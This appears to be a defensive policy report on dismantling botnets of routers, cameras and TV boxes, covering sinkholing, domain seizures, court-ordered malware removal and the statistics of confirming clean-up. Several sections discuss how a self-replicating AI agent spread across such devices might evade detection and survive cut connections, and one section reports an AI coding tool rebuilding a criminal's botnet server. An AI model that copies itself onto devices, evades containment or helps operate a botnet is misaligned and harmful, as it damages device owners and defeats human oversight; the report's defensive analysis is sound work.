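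The newest large count is for XCPE, the Videostrong botnet. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reported that it contained more than 1.3 million boxes, a number that Synthient's founder called "highly conservative". Google expected the takedown to cut off access to at least 10 million further devices. These are a separate population, because Videostrong's criminal partners also spread their software by other routes. The clean-up therefore involves about 1.3 million devices, or more than 11 million if the partners' software counts as part of the same infection.

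### From an address to an owner and a remedy

Defenders can find out which provider to contact from an IP address alone, because public registries list who holds each block. The provider can usually work out which customer was using the address if the defenders report the exact time. If several customers share the address, the provider also needs the port number to tell their connections apart. This identifies only the household, where a television box, two cameras and a printer may all use the same connection.

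Researchers try to identify an infected device by examining what it sends when a scanner connects to it, such as a login prompt or a security certificate. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1.8 million such responses from addresses with Mirai infections and could tie only 31.5 percent to a type of device, a maker or a model. Security certificates were informative in 79 percent of cases, but remote login prompts in only about 5 percent. In Herwig and colleagues' study of Hajime, more than 93 percent of the devices remained unidentified for four of the five processor types it infected. For the fifth, about two-thirds were MikroTik routers.

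Some devices report model names too generic to help identify them, such as "TV BOX" and "SmartTV", which are both on XLab's list of models for Kimwolf. Brand names can also mislead. Krebs describes MECOOL-branded boxes that the Chinese company Skyworth sold with Videostrong's malware inside, so an owner who complained to the brand would not have reached the company behind the infection.

Defenders need the exact model and firmware version because the remedy depends on them. TP-Link wrote updates for some of its discontinued routers but not for others, so two routers that look alike may need different treatment. Each additional kind of hardware means more work. Hajime had separate versions for its five processor types, and a clean-up program built for one would not run on another. Engineers also need working examples of each model to test repairs on, because an untested repair might disable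 the device. The XCPE malware turned up in karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth equipment, and a failed repair matters much more on telehealth equipment than on the other two.

Internet providers are a more manageable group. On one day in September 2016, ten networks contained 44 percent of Mirai's infections and a hundred contained 79 percent. Contacting a hundred providers is feasible, but researchers would have to do it every day because addresses change.

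The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organization, does much of that routine work. It collects data from sinkholes, decoys and its own daily scans of the internet, sorts the results by network, and sends free daily reports to the providers and national response teams that subscribe. A report typically lists each device's IP address, the time, and the kind of infection or weakness. Research groups therefore don't each have to find and persuade thousands of contacts, and police have somewhere to send the logs from a seized server. But Shadowserver doesn't know who a provider's customers are and can't make the provider warn them, and many customers ignore warnings.

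Reports that include a crawler's unverified addresses could also lead a provider to pursue customers who have no infection. Rossow and colleagues therefore passed on only the addresses they had verified.

### Showing that no infection is left

Suppose that defenders have cleaned a million devices and want to check the result. They test a random sample and find nothing. If a share *p* of all the devices is still infected, the probability that a sample of *n* devices contains none of them is

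(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent. For a large sample that is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A clean sample of 10,000 gives a bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent, so about 300 devices in the million could still be infected.

A clean sample of 100,000 would lower the bound to about 30 infections. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a single remaining infection, defenders would have to test 950,000 of the million devices, so they might as well test them all. Three hundred leftover infections may be tolerable with ordinary malware, but not with an agent that can spread again from one copy.

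Even this bound is too low, because it assumes the test recognizes every infected device. If the test recognizes only half of them, the bound doubles to 600, and if it recognizes one in ten, the bound is 3,000. A test based on network traffic misses infected devices that stay silent, because they contact no sinkhole and attack no decoy. If all the remaining infections were silent, a clean result from such a test would set no upper limit. Defenders would have trouble estimating how many infections they were missing, because they can measure a test's accuracy only on infections they already know about.

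The sample is unlikely to be random either. Internet-wide scans reach only devices that accept outside connections, and owners who volunteer for an inspection are probably more careful than average. A device that passes a check may also become infected again later.

False alarms also become a problem once infections are rare. If a test wrongly flags one clean device in a thousand, checking the whole million would produce about 1,000 false alarms and find at most a few hundred infected devices. A technician could settle doubtful cases by reading a device's memory chips directly, without relying on its software. At an hour per device, one person would need about five working years to check a sample of 10,000 this way.

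### Would an AI agent be easier to see?

Some AI agents carry their own model and have to move large files, some have parts that must communicate steadily, and some use a lot of processing power for inference. These traits can make an agent easier to find than ordinary malware, but they help less on household devices than one might expect.

A router that only relays messages needs no model. Television boxes that share a model need larger files, but they are built to stream video, and each box's part of the model in Zhou and Freeman's test was only about as much data as half an hour of high-definition film. The steady traffic between the boxes may be even smaller, because each box passes on only a few thousand numbers per token, perhaps 10 kilobytes. At the speed Zhou and Freeman measured, that is about 4 kilobytes a second while the model writes an answer, less than 1 percent of a typical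 high-definition stream.

Steady traffic doesn't necessarily lead anyone to act, either. According to Krebs on Security, a botnet called Popa forced millions of television boxes to relay other people's traffic for four years before researchers linked it to a commercial proxy company in June 2026. Heavy processing is even harder to notice from outside. An owner might notice a box running hot or films stuttering, but would probably blame cheap hardware.

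The argument is stronger for larger machines. A server with powerful graphics processors usually has a power bill and some record of which programs are running, and its administrator may well ask why it is busy at night.

An agent may be easier to detect when it spreads than when it runs inference. Antonakakis and colleagues could count Mirai infections because the malware constantly scanned the internet, and an agent looking for new devices would also have to contact unfamiliar machines, including decoys. But Mirai left the same mark on every message, while the Toronto worm chose its attacks to suit each target. Defenders might therefore record many of an agent's attacks without realizing that they were related. Nobody was defending the network in the worm's trials, so the trials don't show how soon anyone would have noticed it.

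## Cutting communication between infected devices

Once defenders know which names and addresses an infected device contacts, they can cut it off without accessing the device. They can take over the domain name it looks up, have internet providers redirect its traffic, or give it false information about the other members of its botnet. One operation can reach millions of devices this way, including unpatchable ones. But the malicious code stays on all of them, so this disrupts or contains the infection without eradicating it. How much this would hinder an AI agent depends on what it uses its connections for.

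### From a court order to an idle device

Most malware contains the domain name of its command server, which lets the operator move the server without updating every infected device. The device looks up the server's address in the Domain Name System, a worldwide directory that the operator doesn't control. The address listed for the name can be changed by the registrar that sold it to the operator or by the registry that runs the list of all names with the same ending, such as .com.

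To seize a domain in the United States, investigators first describe in a sworn statement how criminals use it. If a judge signs a seizure warrant, agents serve it on the registrar or the registry, which replaces the domain's name servers (the machines that answer lookups for it) with ones the government has chosen. After the FBI acted against the proxy service NetNut in July 2026, the registration record for netnut.io listed two FBI name servers, as Brian Krebs noted on KrebsOnSecurity (2026). One reader found that ordinary lookups still returned the old servers three days later, probably because providers store earlier answers for a while.

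If the server at the new address only displays a government seizure notice, the malware on the infected device gets a reply it can't use and generally tries again later. A sinkhole instead accepts the connection and logs the device's address and the time. When police redirected more than 1,500 domains of the Andromeda botnet in 2017, Microsoft logged around two million addresses from 223 countries and territories in 48 hours, according to ITPro's *Task force silences massive Andromeda botnet*. Police pass such logs to national response teams so they can help get the devices cleaned, according to NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cyber security center.

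The malware still runs on the device, the flaw that let it in is still open, and the device may go on contacting the sinkhole for years. Defenders have to keep the domain registered all that time, because anyone else who obtained it could take control of the devices still contacting it. A sinkhole could in principle reply with a command that deletes the malware, but that raises separate legal questions.

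*Zero Botnets* (Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, 2021) describes a typical takedown as a process of months to years in which defenders identify the victims and infected machines, analyze the malware, patch what they can, and seize the domains.

### The legal basis

American prosecutors rely mainly on forfeiture law, which lets the government take property used to commit a crime. With botnets, the crime is usually a breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. In March 2026, investigators used warrants to seize American-registered domains and virtual servers belonging to four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) put their combined size at more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, cameras, routers and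 similar equipment.

A seizure warrant only lets the government take property, so prosecutors who want to redirect a botnet's traffic or interfere with its peer-to-peer connections can ask a court for an injunction. Two federal statutes, 18 U.S.C. 1345 and 2521, allow injunctions against continuing fraud and against illegal interception of communications. These statutes fit a botnet that steals banking passwords much better than one that only floods websites with traffic. Kepner and colleagues similarly complain that governments do too little about botnets that aren't engaged in significant fraud or wiretapping. An AI agent that spread without stealing anything might fall into the same gap. Breaking into the devices would still look like hacking, but it is unclear how a court would treat a break-in that no person intended.

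Companies can also sue. Microsoft set the pattern in 2010 when it sued the unnamed operators of the Waledac botnet. A federal judge issued a temporary restraining order without warning the defendants, who might otherwise have moved their servers, and the registry for .com cut off 277 domains. Such suits typically combine the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets victims sue, with claims of trademark infringement and trespass. In 2025 Google sued the operators of BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million television boxes and other Android devices, under the same act and racketeering law. In January 2026 Google also went to court over the domains of IPIDEA, then one of the largest proxy networks, according to iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*.

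A company usually doesn't need a court order to act on its own network or against its own customers. Lumen, which runs a large part of the internet's long-distance cabling, blocked more than 550 command servers of the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets by discarding traffic to them. According to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*, Kimwolf's operators restored service within hours, and Lumen kept blocking new servers as they appeared.

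### Conficker and the arithmetic of domain names

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Every day, each infected computer used a formula and the date to generate a new list of domain names, then tried to contact them. The operator also knew the formula and could send new instructions by registering just one of those names in advance.

The first versions of Conficker generated 250 domain names a day. Researchers worked out the formula. In February 2009, Microsoft, several registries, security companies and ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, formed a group to register or block the names before Conficker's operator could register them. The operator responded with a version that, from April 1, 2009, generated 50,000 names a day under about 110 endings, most belonging to individual countries. Each infected computer tried 500 of the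 50,000 names a day.

If defenders missed a single name on one day, an infected computer had a 500 in 50,000 chance of trying it, or 1 percent. With five million infected computers, that would still hand the operator about 50,000 of them. If defenders missed one name every day for a month, the share of computers that found at least one would be

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

The group therefore needed registries in more than a hundred countries to cooperate every day. Most of this cooperation was voluntary, since no single court could have ordered it. The group also risked harming legitimate sites, because the formula sometimes produced a domain name that somebody already owned. One of the names for March 13, 2009, belonged to Southwest Airlines.

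The campaign largely worked. The operator never regained general control through the domains, and the group's sinkholes logged several million addresses a day. But the newer version could also pass files directly between infected computers, and in April 2009 the operator used this route to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on some of them. Millions of computers stayed infected long afterward.

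### Gameover Zeus, an early peer-to-peer takedown

Gameover Zeus, which stole banking passwords and delivered the CryptoLocker ransomware, ran mainly as a peer-to-peer botnet. The FBI estimated in 2014 that it had infected between 500,000 and one million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, and caused more than $100 million in losses. If an infected computer lost contact with its peers, it used a formula that generated up to 1,000 domain names a week.

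Defenders had to close both routes at about the same time, because the operator could have used either one to repair the other. According to CrowdStrike, a security company that took part, the defenders worked out the formula and sent the resulting domains to a sinkhole. Meanwhile, they spread a controlled list of peers through the botnet, which gradually cut the infected computers off from the operator and connected them to the sinkhole. They also disrupted the operator's servers so that he couldn't retake the botnet in the first few hours.

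A federal court in Pittsburgh authorized the redirection under the fraud and interception statutes. In July 2014, about six weeks after the operation began, the Justice Department told the court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server. Clean-up by owners and internet providers had reduced infections by 31 percent, so more than two-thirds of the computers still carried the malware, even though its operator no longer controlled them. By then researchers had found a new version of Gameover Zeus that did not use the peer-to-peer network. It had to infect new computers because the operator could not reach the old ones.

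### Germany's order on BADBOX

Both of those botnets ran on personal computers. In December 2024 Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, acted against malware on up to 30,000 digital picture frames, media players and similar products in the country. The malware, BADBOX, was already in the firmware when people bought the devices, which ran outdated versions of Android.

The BSI ordered every internet provider in Germany with more than 100,000 customers to redirect traffic for BADBOX's command servers to a sinkhole, instead of taking over the domains itself. Section 7c of the BSI Act, as it then stood, let the office give such orders to large providers when it identified a serious threat. An infected picture frame in Munich that looked up its usual command server would reach the sinkhole, wherever the domain's registrar was based. The BSI said there was no acute danger to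 these devices as long as the redirection lasted, but still advised owners to disconnect them.

A national order of this kind is a useful model for unpatchable devices because it needs nothing from the manufacturer or a foreign court. However, it protects only one country. Within days of the order, the security company Bitsight had counted more than 192,000 devices with BADBOX, most of them in countries such as Russia, China and India. Such an order also works only on names and addresses that the authority already knows.

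### Sality, after 23 years

The largest recent test of peer-to-peer sinkholing took place on August 31, 2026, when CrowdStrike and police in several countries cut the connections of Sality, a botnet of Windows computers that had been running since 2003. *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (The Sofia Globe, 2026) relays a Europol statement that puts the botnet's peak at up to one million machines and gives 11 million as the number of internet addresses ever linked to it. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) instead reports more than 11 million infected devices.

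By 2026 far fewer infected machines were left. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reported that the operation cut off more than 15,000, about 1.5 percent of the peak. Gridinsoft's *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* says that CrowdStrike's report now gives more than 33,000. The count may have grown as more computers came online and contacted the sinkholes. By either count, most of this very old botnet's decline happened before defenders cut off what remained.

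Each computer infected with Sality kept a list of "super peers", infected computers that others could reach from outside and relayed information through the botnet. CrowdStrike inserted false entries into these lists, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. The machines dropped their real peers and kept only sinkholes, so they could no longer receive commands or new malware. This worked because the malware followed a fixed protocol and didn't verify its peers' identities. A CrowdStrike researcher called the operation the company's most complex botnet takeover.

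As with Gameover Zeus, closing one route wasn't enough, because infected machines could also download new malware from certain websites. American agents seized the domains registered in the United States, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* also credits Shadowserver, which is working with internet providers to find and notify the owners of infected machines. Europol had been supporting work on Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly planning calls in the final weeks before the takedown.

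CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* notes that the operation did not remove any malware. For about eight years, Sality had mainly installed EggJagger, a program that watches the clipboard for a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the criminal's own. CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger brought in at least $150,000. It doesn't need a new command for each theft, so existing copies can presumably keep stealing. Sality also began as a virus that attached itself to program files, and a sinkhole can't stop someone from carrying an infected file to another computer on a memory stick.

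Kapko reports that CrowdStrike considers the botnet beyond recovery. That is plausible for the isolated machines. But police have arrested nobody, and The Record points out that the operator could try to build a replacement.

### Addresses that no registrar controls

Domain seizure works because a company can change the domain's record. Kimwolf, the botnet of television boxes, has moved away from relying on such records. XLab found that unknown parties had taken down Kimwolf's domains at least three times before the botnet began publishing its command address through the Ethereum Name Service, a directory on the Ethereum blockchain.

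A blockchain is a public ledger copied across thousands of computers. A registrar can rewrite an ordinary domain record when a court orders it to, but for a record in the ledger there is "no company to serve with a law enforcement order", according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. The rebuilt version of Kimwolf also has a second, hidden channel in case the first one fails. This version had been active since February 2026, so the seizures in March did not prompt it. Researchers don't know whether the original developers or somebody else wrote it.

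Such a botnet is harder to seize, but defenders can still disrupt it. The ledger is public, so they can read a new command address as soon as the infected devices can. The address leads to a real server, which has a host and an internet connection. Lumen's blocking works on such a server however the devices found it, although defenders have to repeat it whenever the operator moves. A server in a country that won't cooperate is a bigger obstacle, and researchers traced the machines behind this version of Kimwolf to Russia.

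Glassworm, a botnet that targeted software developers, used four command channels, one of them on the Solana blockchain. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* states that conventional means cannot take the Solana channel offline, but the company and its partners still disrupted the botnet in May 2026.

### NetNut, a botnet with shareholders

NetNut was the proxy company behind Popa, the botnet of smart TVs and streaming boxes. Its owner, the Nasdaq-listed Israeli company Alarum Technologies, was easy to find, unlike Sality's operator. On July 2, 2026, the FBI, working with Google, Lumen and others, seized hundreds of domains. Alarum promised to cooperate with the investigation, and its shares lost about two-thirds of their value within a week.

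Even so, the FBI's seizure notice at first appeared on netnut.com while the company's main site, netnut.io, was still selling proxies. Poireault (2026), in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*, cites experts who attribute this to differences between registrars and jurisdictions. It probably mattered little, because the botnet's command servers were already down and the infected devices didn't depend on the sales site.

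Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) estimates that NetNut had at least two million devices and that the operation reduced the number available to it "by millions". Google closed accounts that NetNut used to control its malware, and had Play Protect, Android's built-in security system, disable apps containing NetNut's code. But Play Protect covers only devices that Google has certified. Many of the boxes in Popa ran unofficial versions of Android, so the code is presumably still on them.

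The operation may also have slowed other botnets. Criminals had used proxy services to reach devices behind home routers and infect them with Kimwolf and variants of Mirai, so closing a proxy network removes one way to reach those devices. But Google warns that a proxy company that loses its own devices tends to buy capacity from competitors, as IPIDEA did after January. Its customers then route their traffic through the competitors' infected television boxes.

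### An operator who let an AI move the server

TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, from the security company Trend Micro, examines more than 200 session logs of a Russian-speaking criminal who used Gemini CLI, Google's AI tool for programmers, to run a botnet of eight computers at a dental clinic. On March 23, 2026, after security software began blocking the old connections, the criminal told the AI to move the botnet to a new command server. The AI set up the server, fixed the errors that came up, and had it running six minutes later.

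The six minutes exclude the time it took to get the infected computers back. When the criminal returned from a break about an hour and a half later, the AI reported that none had connected. It eventually found that the old server was still receiving part of the traffic and told the criminal to switch that server off. All the computers were back two hours and 40 minutes after the first instruction, though that includes the break.

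TrendAI concludes that takedowns are less effective when criminals can rebuild faster than defenders can respond. This seems right for servers, because the instructions and code for the whole operation fit into three text files of about 5 kilobytes, so an operator who loses a server loses very little. The case is weaker evidence about domain seizures, because nobody had seized the criminal's domains and the infected computers could still reach the new server through the existing connection service. An AI's ability to build a server in six minutes doesn't help if the devices are all contacting a sinkhole.

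Fast recovery is not new either. Kimwolf's operators, who ran a botnet of hundreds of thousands of devices, got around Lumen's blocks within hours. The more important change may be that less skill is required, since the AI did all the coding and about 90 percent of the debugging. A human still chose the goals, and the AI refused when the criminal asked for a self-spreading program.

### What a cut connection would do to an AI agent

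Malware like AVrecon uses its connection to receive orders. An AI agent might need a connection to run its model, if the model is split across several devices or hosted on a distant machine. Losing the connection would then disrupt the agent more than it would disrupt malware like AVrecon.

| Where the model runs | Effect of cutting communication | Closest public test |
|---|---|---|
| Split between small devices | The model stops producing output | Anthropic's 15 television boxes |
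| On a distant machine | The device goes idle, but the model keeps running | Anthropic's eight emulated Android devices; the weaker machines in the Toronto trials |
| Whole on one machine | The copy keeps running but loses contact with the others | Palisade's servers; the GPU machines in the Toronto trials |

A model split between television boxes is the most vulnerable to cut connections. If its group loses one connection, the model can't work out a fix, because its reasoning depends on that connection. Only ordinary software written in advance and stored on the boxes, or another group that still worked, could restore it. That software would be vulnerable to the methods that worked on Sality, provided defenders understood its protocol. A provider can't easily cut traffic between boxes inside one home, but few homes have 15 of them.

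If the model runs elsewhere, cutting its connection to an infected device leaves the device idle but the agent intact. The model could look for a new route to its devices or, if they are unpatchable, break into them again through the same flaw. Defenders would also need to shut down the distant machine or close the agent's account, as the Gameover Zeus operation had to include the operator's servers. Neither Anthropic nor the Toronto team measured how quickly an agent would recover from such a cut.

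An agent that runs entirely on one machine needs no instructions from elsewhere. The chain of copies in Palisade's study had no command server to seize. A sinkhole could stop an agent from exchanging information with other copies, which might slow it down or make several copies attack the same targets. But the agent would still have an internet connection and could keep scanning for victims and copying itself to them.

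The tests that used small devices all fall into the first two rows. In each test, the device needed a connection to other boxes or to a larger machine. The self-contained copies ran on computers with powerful graphics processors. On present evidence, cutting communication should work well against the part of an agent that occupies routers, cameras and television boxes, at least until it finds another connection. It would do much less against the larger machines, which defenders would have to disconnect or clean one by one.

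Defenders may also have less time to study an agent than they had with Conficker and Sality. They could block Conficker's domains in advance because a fixed formula produced them, and they could mislead Sality's machines because their protocol had hardly changed in years. Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code within a seven-day trial. If an agent also changed how its copies communicated, defenders might have to repeat the analysis, and perhaps the court application, for each new version. The BSI's standing power over providers would suit that situation better than a warrant listing particular domains, although the office would still have to find out what to block.

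## Removing malware from private devices by court order

Much malware will delete itself, or at least stop running, if its command server sends the right instruction. Police who have taken over that server can therefore clean infected devices remotely as well as cut them off from the attackers. An American court first allowed something like this in 2011, when the FBI told infected computers to stop running a program called Coreflood. By 2021 the FBI was deleting malicious code without asking the devices' owners first, and in December 2023 it did so on home routers.

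### The usual sequence

Hackers paid by the Chinese government used the malware PlugX to spy on Windows computers. The operation to remove it, which ended in January 2025, followed the sequence that most published warrants describe. Investigators first needed lawful control of a channel through which PlugX received commands. The French security company Sekoia discovered the command server in September 2023, and French police had taken control of it by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. Sekoia had also found that a command from the server could make PlugX delete itself.

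The FBI tested the command to delete PlugX and, according to the Justice Department, confirmed that it didn't disturb a computer's legitimate functions or collect its contents. In August 2024, a federal court in Pennsylvania issued the first of nine warrants. By the time the last one expired on January 3, 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers.

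Law enforcement agents also have to record what they did. The warrant form requires an inventory of what they seized, and in several operations the FBI copied the malicious code as evidence before deleting it.

At least 45,000 American internet addresses had communicated with the PlugX server since September 2023, according to Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025). The FBI removed the malware from fewer than a tenth as many computers. One computer can use many addresses, and some owners had probably replaced or cleaned theirs, so the difference is not a count of computers still infected. But the FBI could only clean computers that contacted the server while a warrant was in force.

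The table compares the main operations.

| Operation | Date | Devices | Number cleaned | Authority | Did the fix survive a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood | April 2011 | Windows computers | About 19,000 uninstall commands; many more computers told to stop | Civil court order; written consent for uninstalling | Stop command no, uninstalling yes |
| Emotet | January–April 2021 | Windows computers | Roughly 1 million | European police powers; US warrant | Yes |
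| Exchange web shells | April 2021 | Email servers | Hundreds | US warrant | Yes, but the flaw stayed open |
| Cyclops Blink | March 2022 | Firewall devices | Command devices only; no figure announced | US warrant | Removal apparently yes, protection no |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | Windows computers | No figure announced; over 700,000 identified | US warrant; partner police | Apparently yes |
| KV | December 2023, announced January 2024 | End-of-support routers | Hundreds | US warrants | Removal yes, protection no |
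| Moobot | January 2024 | Ubiquiti routers | Hundreds, or over 1,000 worldwide | US court order | Apparently yes; a factory reset undid it |
| Flax Typhoon botnet | September 2024 | Routers, cameras and similar devices | No figure announced; over 200,000 in the botnet | US court order | Not stated |
| PlugX | July 2024–January 2025 | Windows computers | About 4,258 in the US | Nine US warrants; French-led action abroad | Yes |
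| Masquerade | April 2026 | TP-Link routers | Thousands, by press accounts | US court order | Apparently yes; a factory reset undid it |
| Gootloader | November 2026 | Web and other servers | Over 100 | US warrants; partner police | Not stated |

### How much the commands removed

Most of the computers in the table that police are known to have cleaned were infected with Emotet. Emotet regularly fetched new versions of itself from servers, so when European police replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written, infected computers around the world downloaded it. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, about 1.6 million computers appeared to have been infected over the previous nine and a half months, more than 45,000 of them in the United States.

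At first, the file only cut the computers off from Emotet's operators. On April 25, 2021, it triggered an uninstall routine on roughly one million machines, as SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reported. The security company Malwarebytes, quoted in TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, found that the routine deleted the settings that started Emotet but failed to move the program's file, so an inactive copy may have stayed on some disks.

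The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in 2023. It redirected the botnet's traffic to FBI servers, which sent infected computers a command to download an uninstaller. The Justice Department's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* gives the number of infected computers that investigators identified, but not how many ran the uninstaller.

Other operations cleaned only the machines that the rest of a botnet depended on. In Cyclops Blink, a botnet that American prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence, a small group of infected firewall devices controlled thousands of other infected devices. The manufacturers released removal tools and instructions, and owners cleaned thousands of devices, but most of the botnet's devices were still infected about three weeks later. The FBI then removed the malware from the controlling devices it had identified and did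 not touch the devices they controlled, according to the Justice Department. It also closed the ports that the operators had used to manage the controlling devices, although restarting a device would reopen its ports.

The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports the most recent case, a similar operation that removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers, some of them hacked WordPress websites. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018 and helped ransomware gangs attack at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million. Investigators relied on internet providers and national response teams, with help from Shadowserver, to find and notify the owners of the infected computers.

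Even a successful removal usually leaves other malware or security flaws behind. In 2021 the FBI deleted hundreds of web shells, small programs that let hackers control a server remotely, from American computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. According to the Justice Department (2021), the FBI didn't fix the flaw the hackers had used to get in or look for anything else they had installed. The operations against Emotet and Qakbot also left other malware in place, including any that those two programs had delivered.

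The FBI's substitute server told only infected computers in the United States to stop running Coreflood, so the case offers a rough test of how much the commands themselves contribute. Each command worked only until the computer restarted, when Coreflood tried to run again and the server had to resend it. Over ten days, the number of daily contacts from infected machines, adjusted to a common starting point, fell by nearly 90 percent in the United States and by more than 75 percent elsewhere, according to the Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011).

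The department presented the difference as evidence that the order worked. The large fall in contacts abroad suggests that most of the decline had other causes, though contacts are an imperfect measure of infected machines. Coreflood could not update itself once the FBI controlled its servers, so antivirus companies could release tools that recognized the latest versions. Such tools are seldom available for routers and cameras. The stop command still gave victims time. One hospital network with about 2,000 infected computers could concentrate on repairs because Coreflood was no longer stealing its data.

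### The KV routers

The operation against the KV botnet is the closest precedent for cleaning unpatchable devices. Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon used infected routers in American homes and small offices to disguise attacks on critical infrastructure as local traffic. The vast majority were Cisco and NetGear models that the manufacturers no longer supported. KV existed only in a router's working memory, so a restart would remove it, but owners didn't know their routers were infected and so had no reason to restart them. A router that did restart could be reinfected through the same flaw.

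A judge in Houston signed the first warrant on December 6, 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, the FBI planned to use the botnet's own functions to collect the addresses of infected routers and of the machines that controlled them. Routers without KV would not respond. The FBI would then order the malware to delete itself, which it had tested on every type of Cisco and NetGear router it had identified in the botnet.

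Deleting the malware alone would have left the routers as exposed as before. The FBI therefore added settings that blocked KV's connections to its controlling machines, according to a second Justice Department affidavit. The settings would make any remaining KV malware communicate only with itself. The FBI also stopped a component that gave the hackers a private connection into the router. These steps did not affect other malware, which the FBI said it would not remove.

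A restart would undo all of the protective settings. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* presents this partly as a safeguard, because owners could easily reverse the FBI's changes. It was also the main security weakness, since a router that restarted after a power cut would be free of KV but vulnerable to reinfection. If each router restarted at random about once every three months on average, more than a quarter would lose their protection within a month.

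The FBI might have been able to make a longer-lasting change, but only by altering more of the router. It told the court that it wasn't asking to install software and described deleting malware and changing settings as "less invasive". Keeping the changes small made the operation easier to justify in court but also made its effects temporary, and the FBI urged owners to replace the routers.

The hackers soon responded. *KV-botnet*, by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, describes a burst of activity that began on December 8, two days after the first warrant. Over the next few days the hackers' server contacted 3,045 devices, apparently to reinfect them. Of these, 2,158 were NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all ProSAFE devices then online. The server exchanged traffic with 630 of the 3,045 on more than one day, which Black Lotus Labs interprets as a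 reinfection rate of about 21 percent. Some of those contacts may have been failed attempts, so the true rate could be lower.

The hackers also had backup servers running by about December 5, before the judge had signed any order. Lumen blocked these servers in early January. By the end of the month, Black Lotus Labs had found no new command servers and considered the main part of the botnet inactive. A related group of infected routers, which the FBI apparently hadn't targeted, shrank from about 1,500 to 650 but kept operating.

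The FBI and Lumen acted within the same few weeks, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Without Lumen's blocking, the hackers would have had more time to reinfect routers as they restarted. Removal seems to have worked because someone was also watching for the hackers' return and could block their new servers.

### Later router operations

A month after the KV warrant, the FBI acted against Moobot, malware that criminals had installed on Ubiquiti routers with unchanged factory passwords. Hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had then taken over the infected routers for espionage. The FBI used Moobot to copy and delete the malicious files and changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. According to the Justice Department, an owner could undo the changes with a factory reset, but this would also restore the factory password. Unlike owners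 of unpatchable KV routers, these owners could fix the problem permanently by choosing a new password.

In September 2024 the FBI disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 routers, cameras and other consumer devices that another Chinese state group, Flax Typhoon, had used. The operators tried to stop the FBI but failed, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

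Operation Masquerade, which the government announced in April 2026, dealt with routers whose settings hackers had changed. The GRU unit also known as APT28 had broken into thousands of TP-Link routers and redirected their address lookups to its own servers. For selected targets, those servers gave false addresses that led to imitations of services such as Microsoft's webmail, where the hackers collected passwords. The Justice Department said the FBI sent commands that gathered evidence, restored the normal lookup settings and closed the hackers' original way in. MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped test the commands.

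The department reported affected routers in more than 23 states but gave no total. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* puts the number in the thousands. The change was not really a patch, since the firmware stayed the same, but it served part of the same purpose, which is useful because TP-Link has left many of its discontinued models without an update. Owners can undo the change by reversing the settings or resetting the router. The department didn't mention that a restart would also undo it, so the settings probably last longer than the KV settings.

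The FBI has not tried to remove malware this way from devices in the largest botnets of 2026. The March action against Aisuru, KimWolf and two other botnets targeted their command systems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Those botnets had far more infected devices than the router operations covered, and probably many more device types, each of which would have needed its own tests.

### One judge and 94 districts

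The United States has 94 federal judicial districts, and a search warrant normally covers only property in the issuing judge's district. When the FBI investigated Playpen, a child abuse forum with more than 150,000 users, a judge in Virginia approved a single warrant that the FBI used to search thousands of users' computers remotely. An appeals court later held that the judge had exceeded her authority under the rules then in force but still allowed the evidence to be used, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Werdene* (2018).

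In 2013 the Justice Department had already asked for a change. It argued that a large botnet investigation would probably need action in all 94 districts and that coordinating 94 warrants was impossible in practice. The new Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure took effect in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), it lets one magistrate judge authorize remote searches and seizures in many districts if two conditions are met:

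- The investigation concerns damage to computers under a particular section of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
- The damaged computers are in at least five districts.
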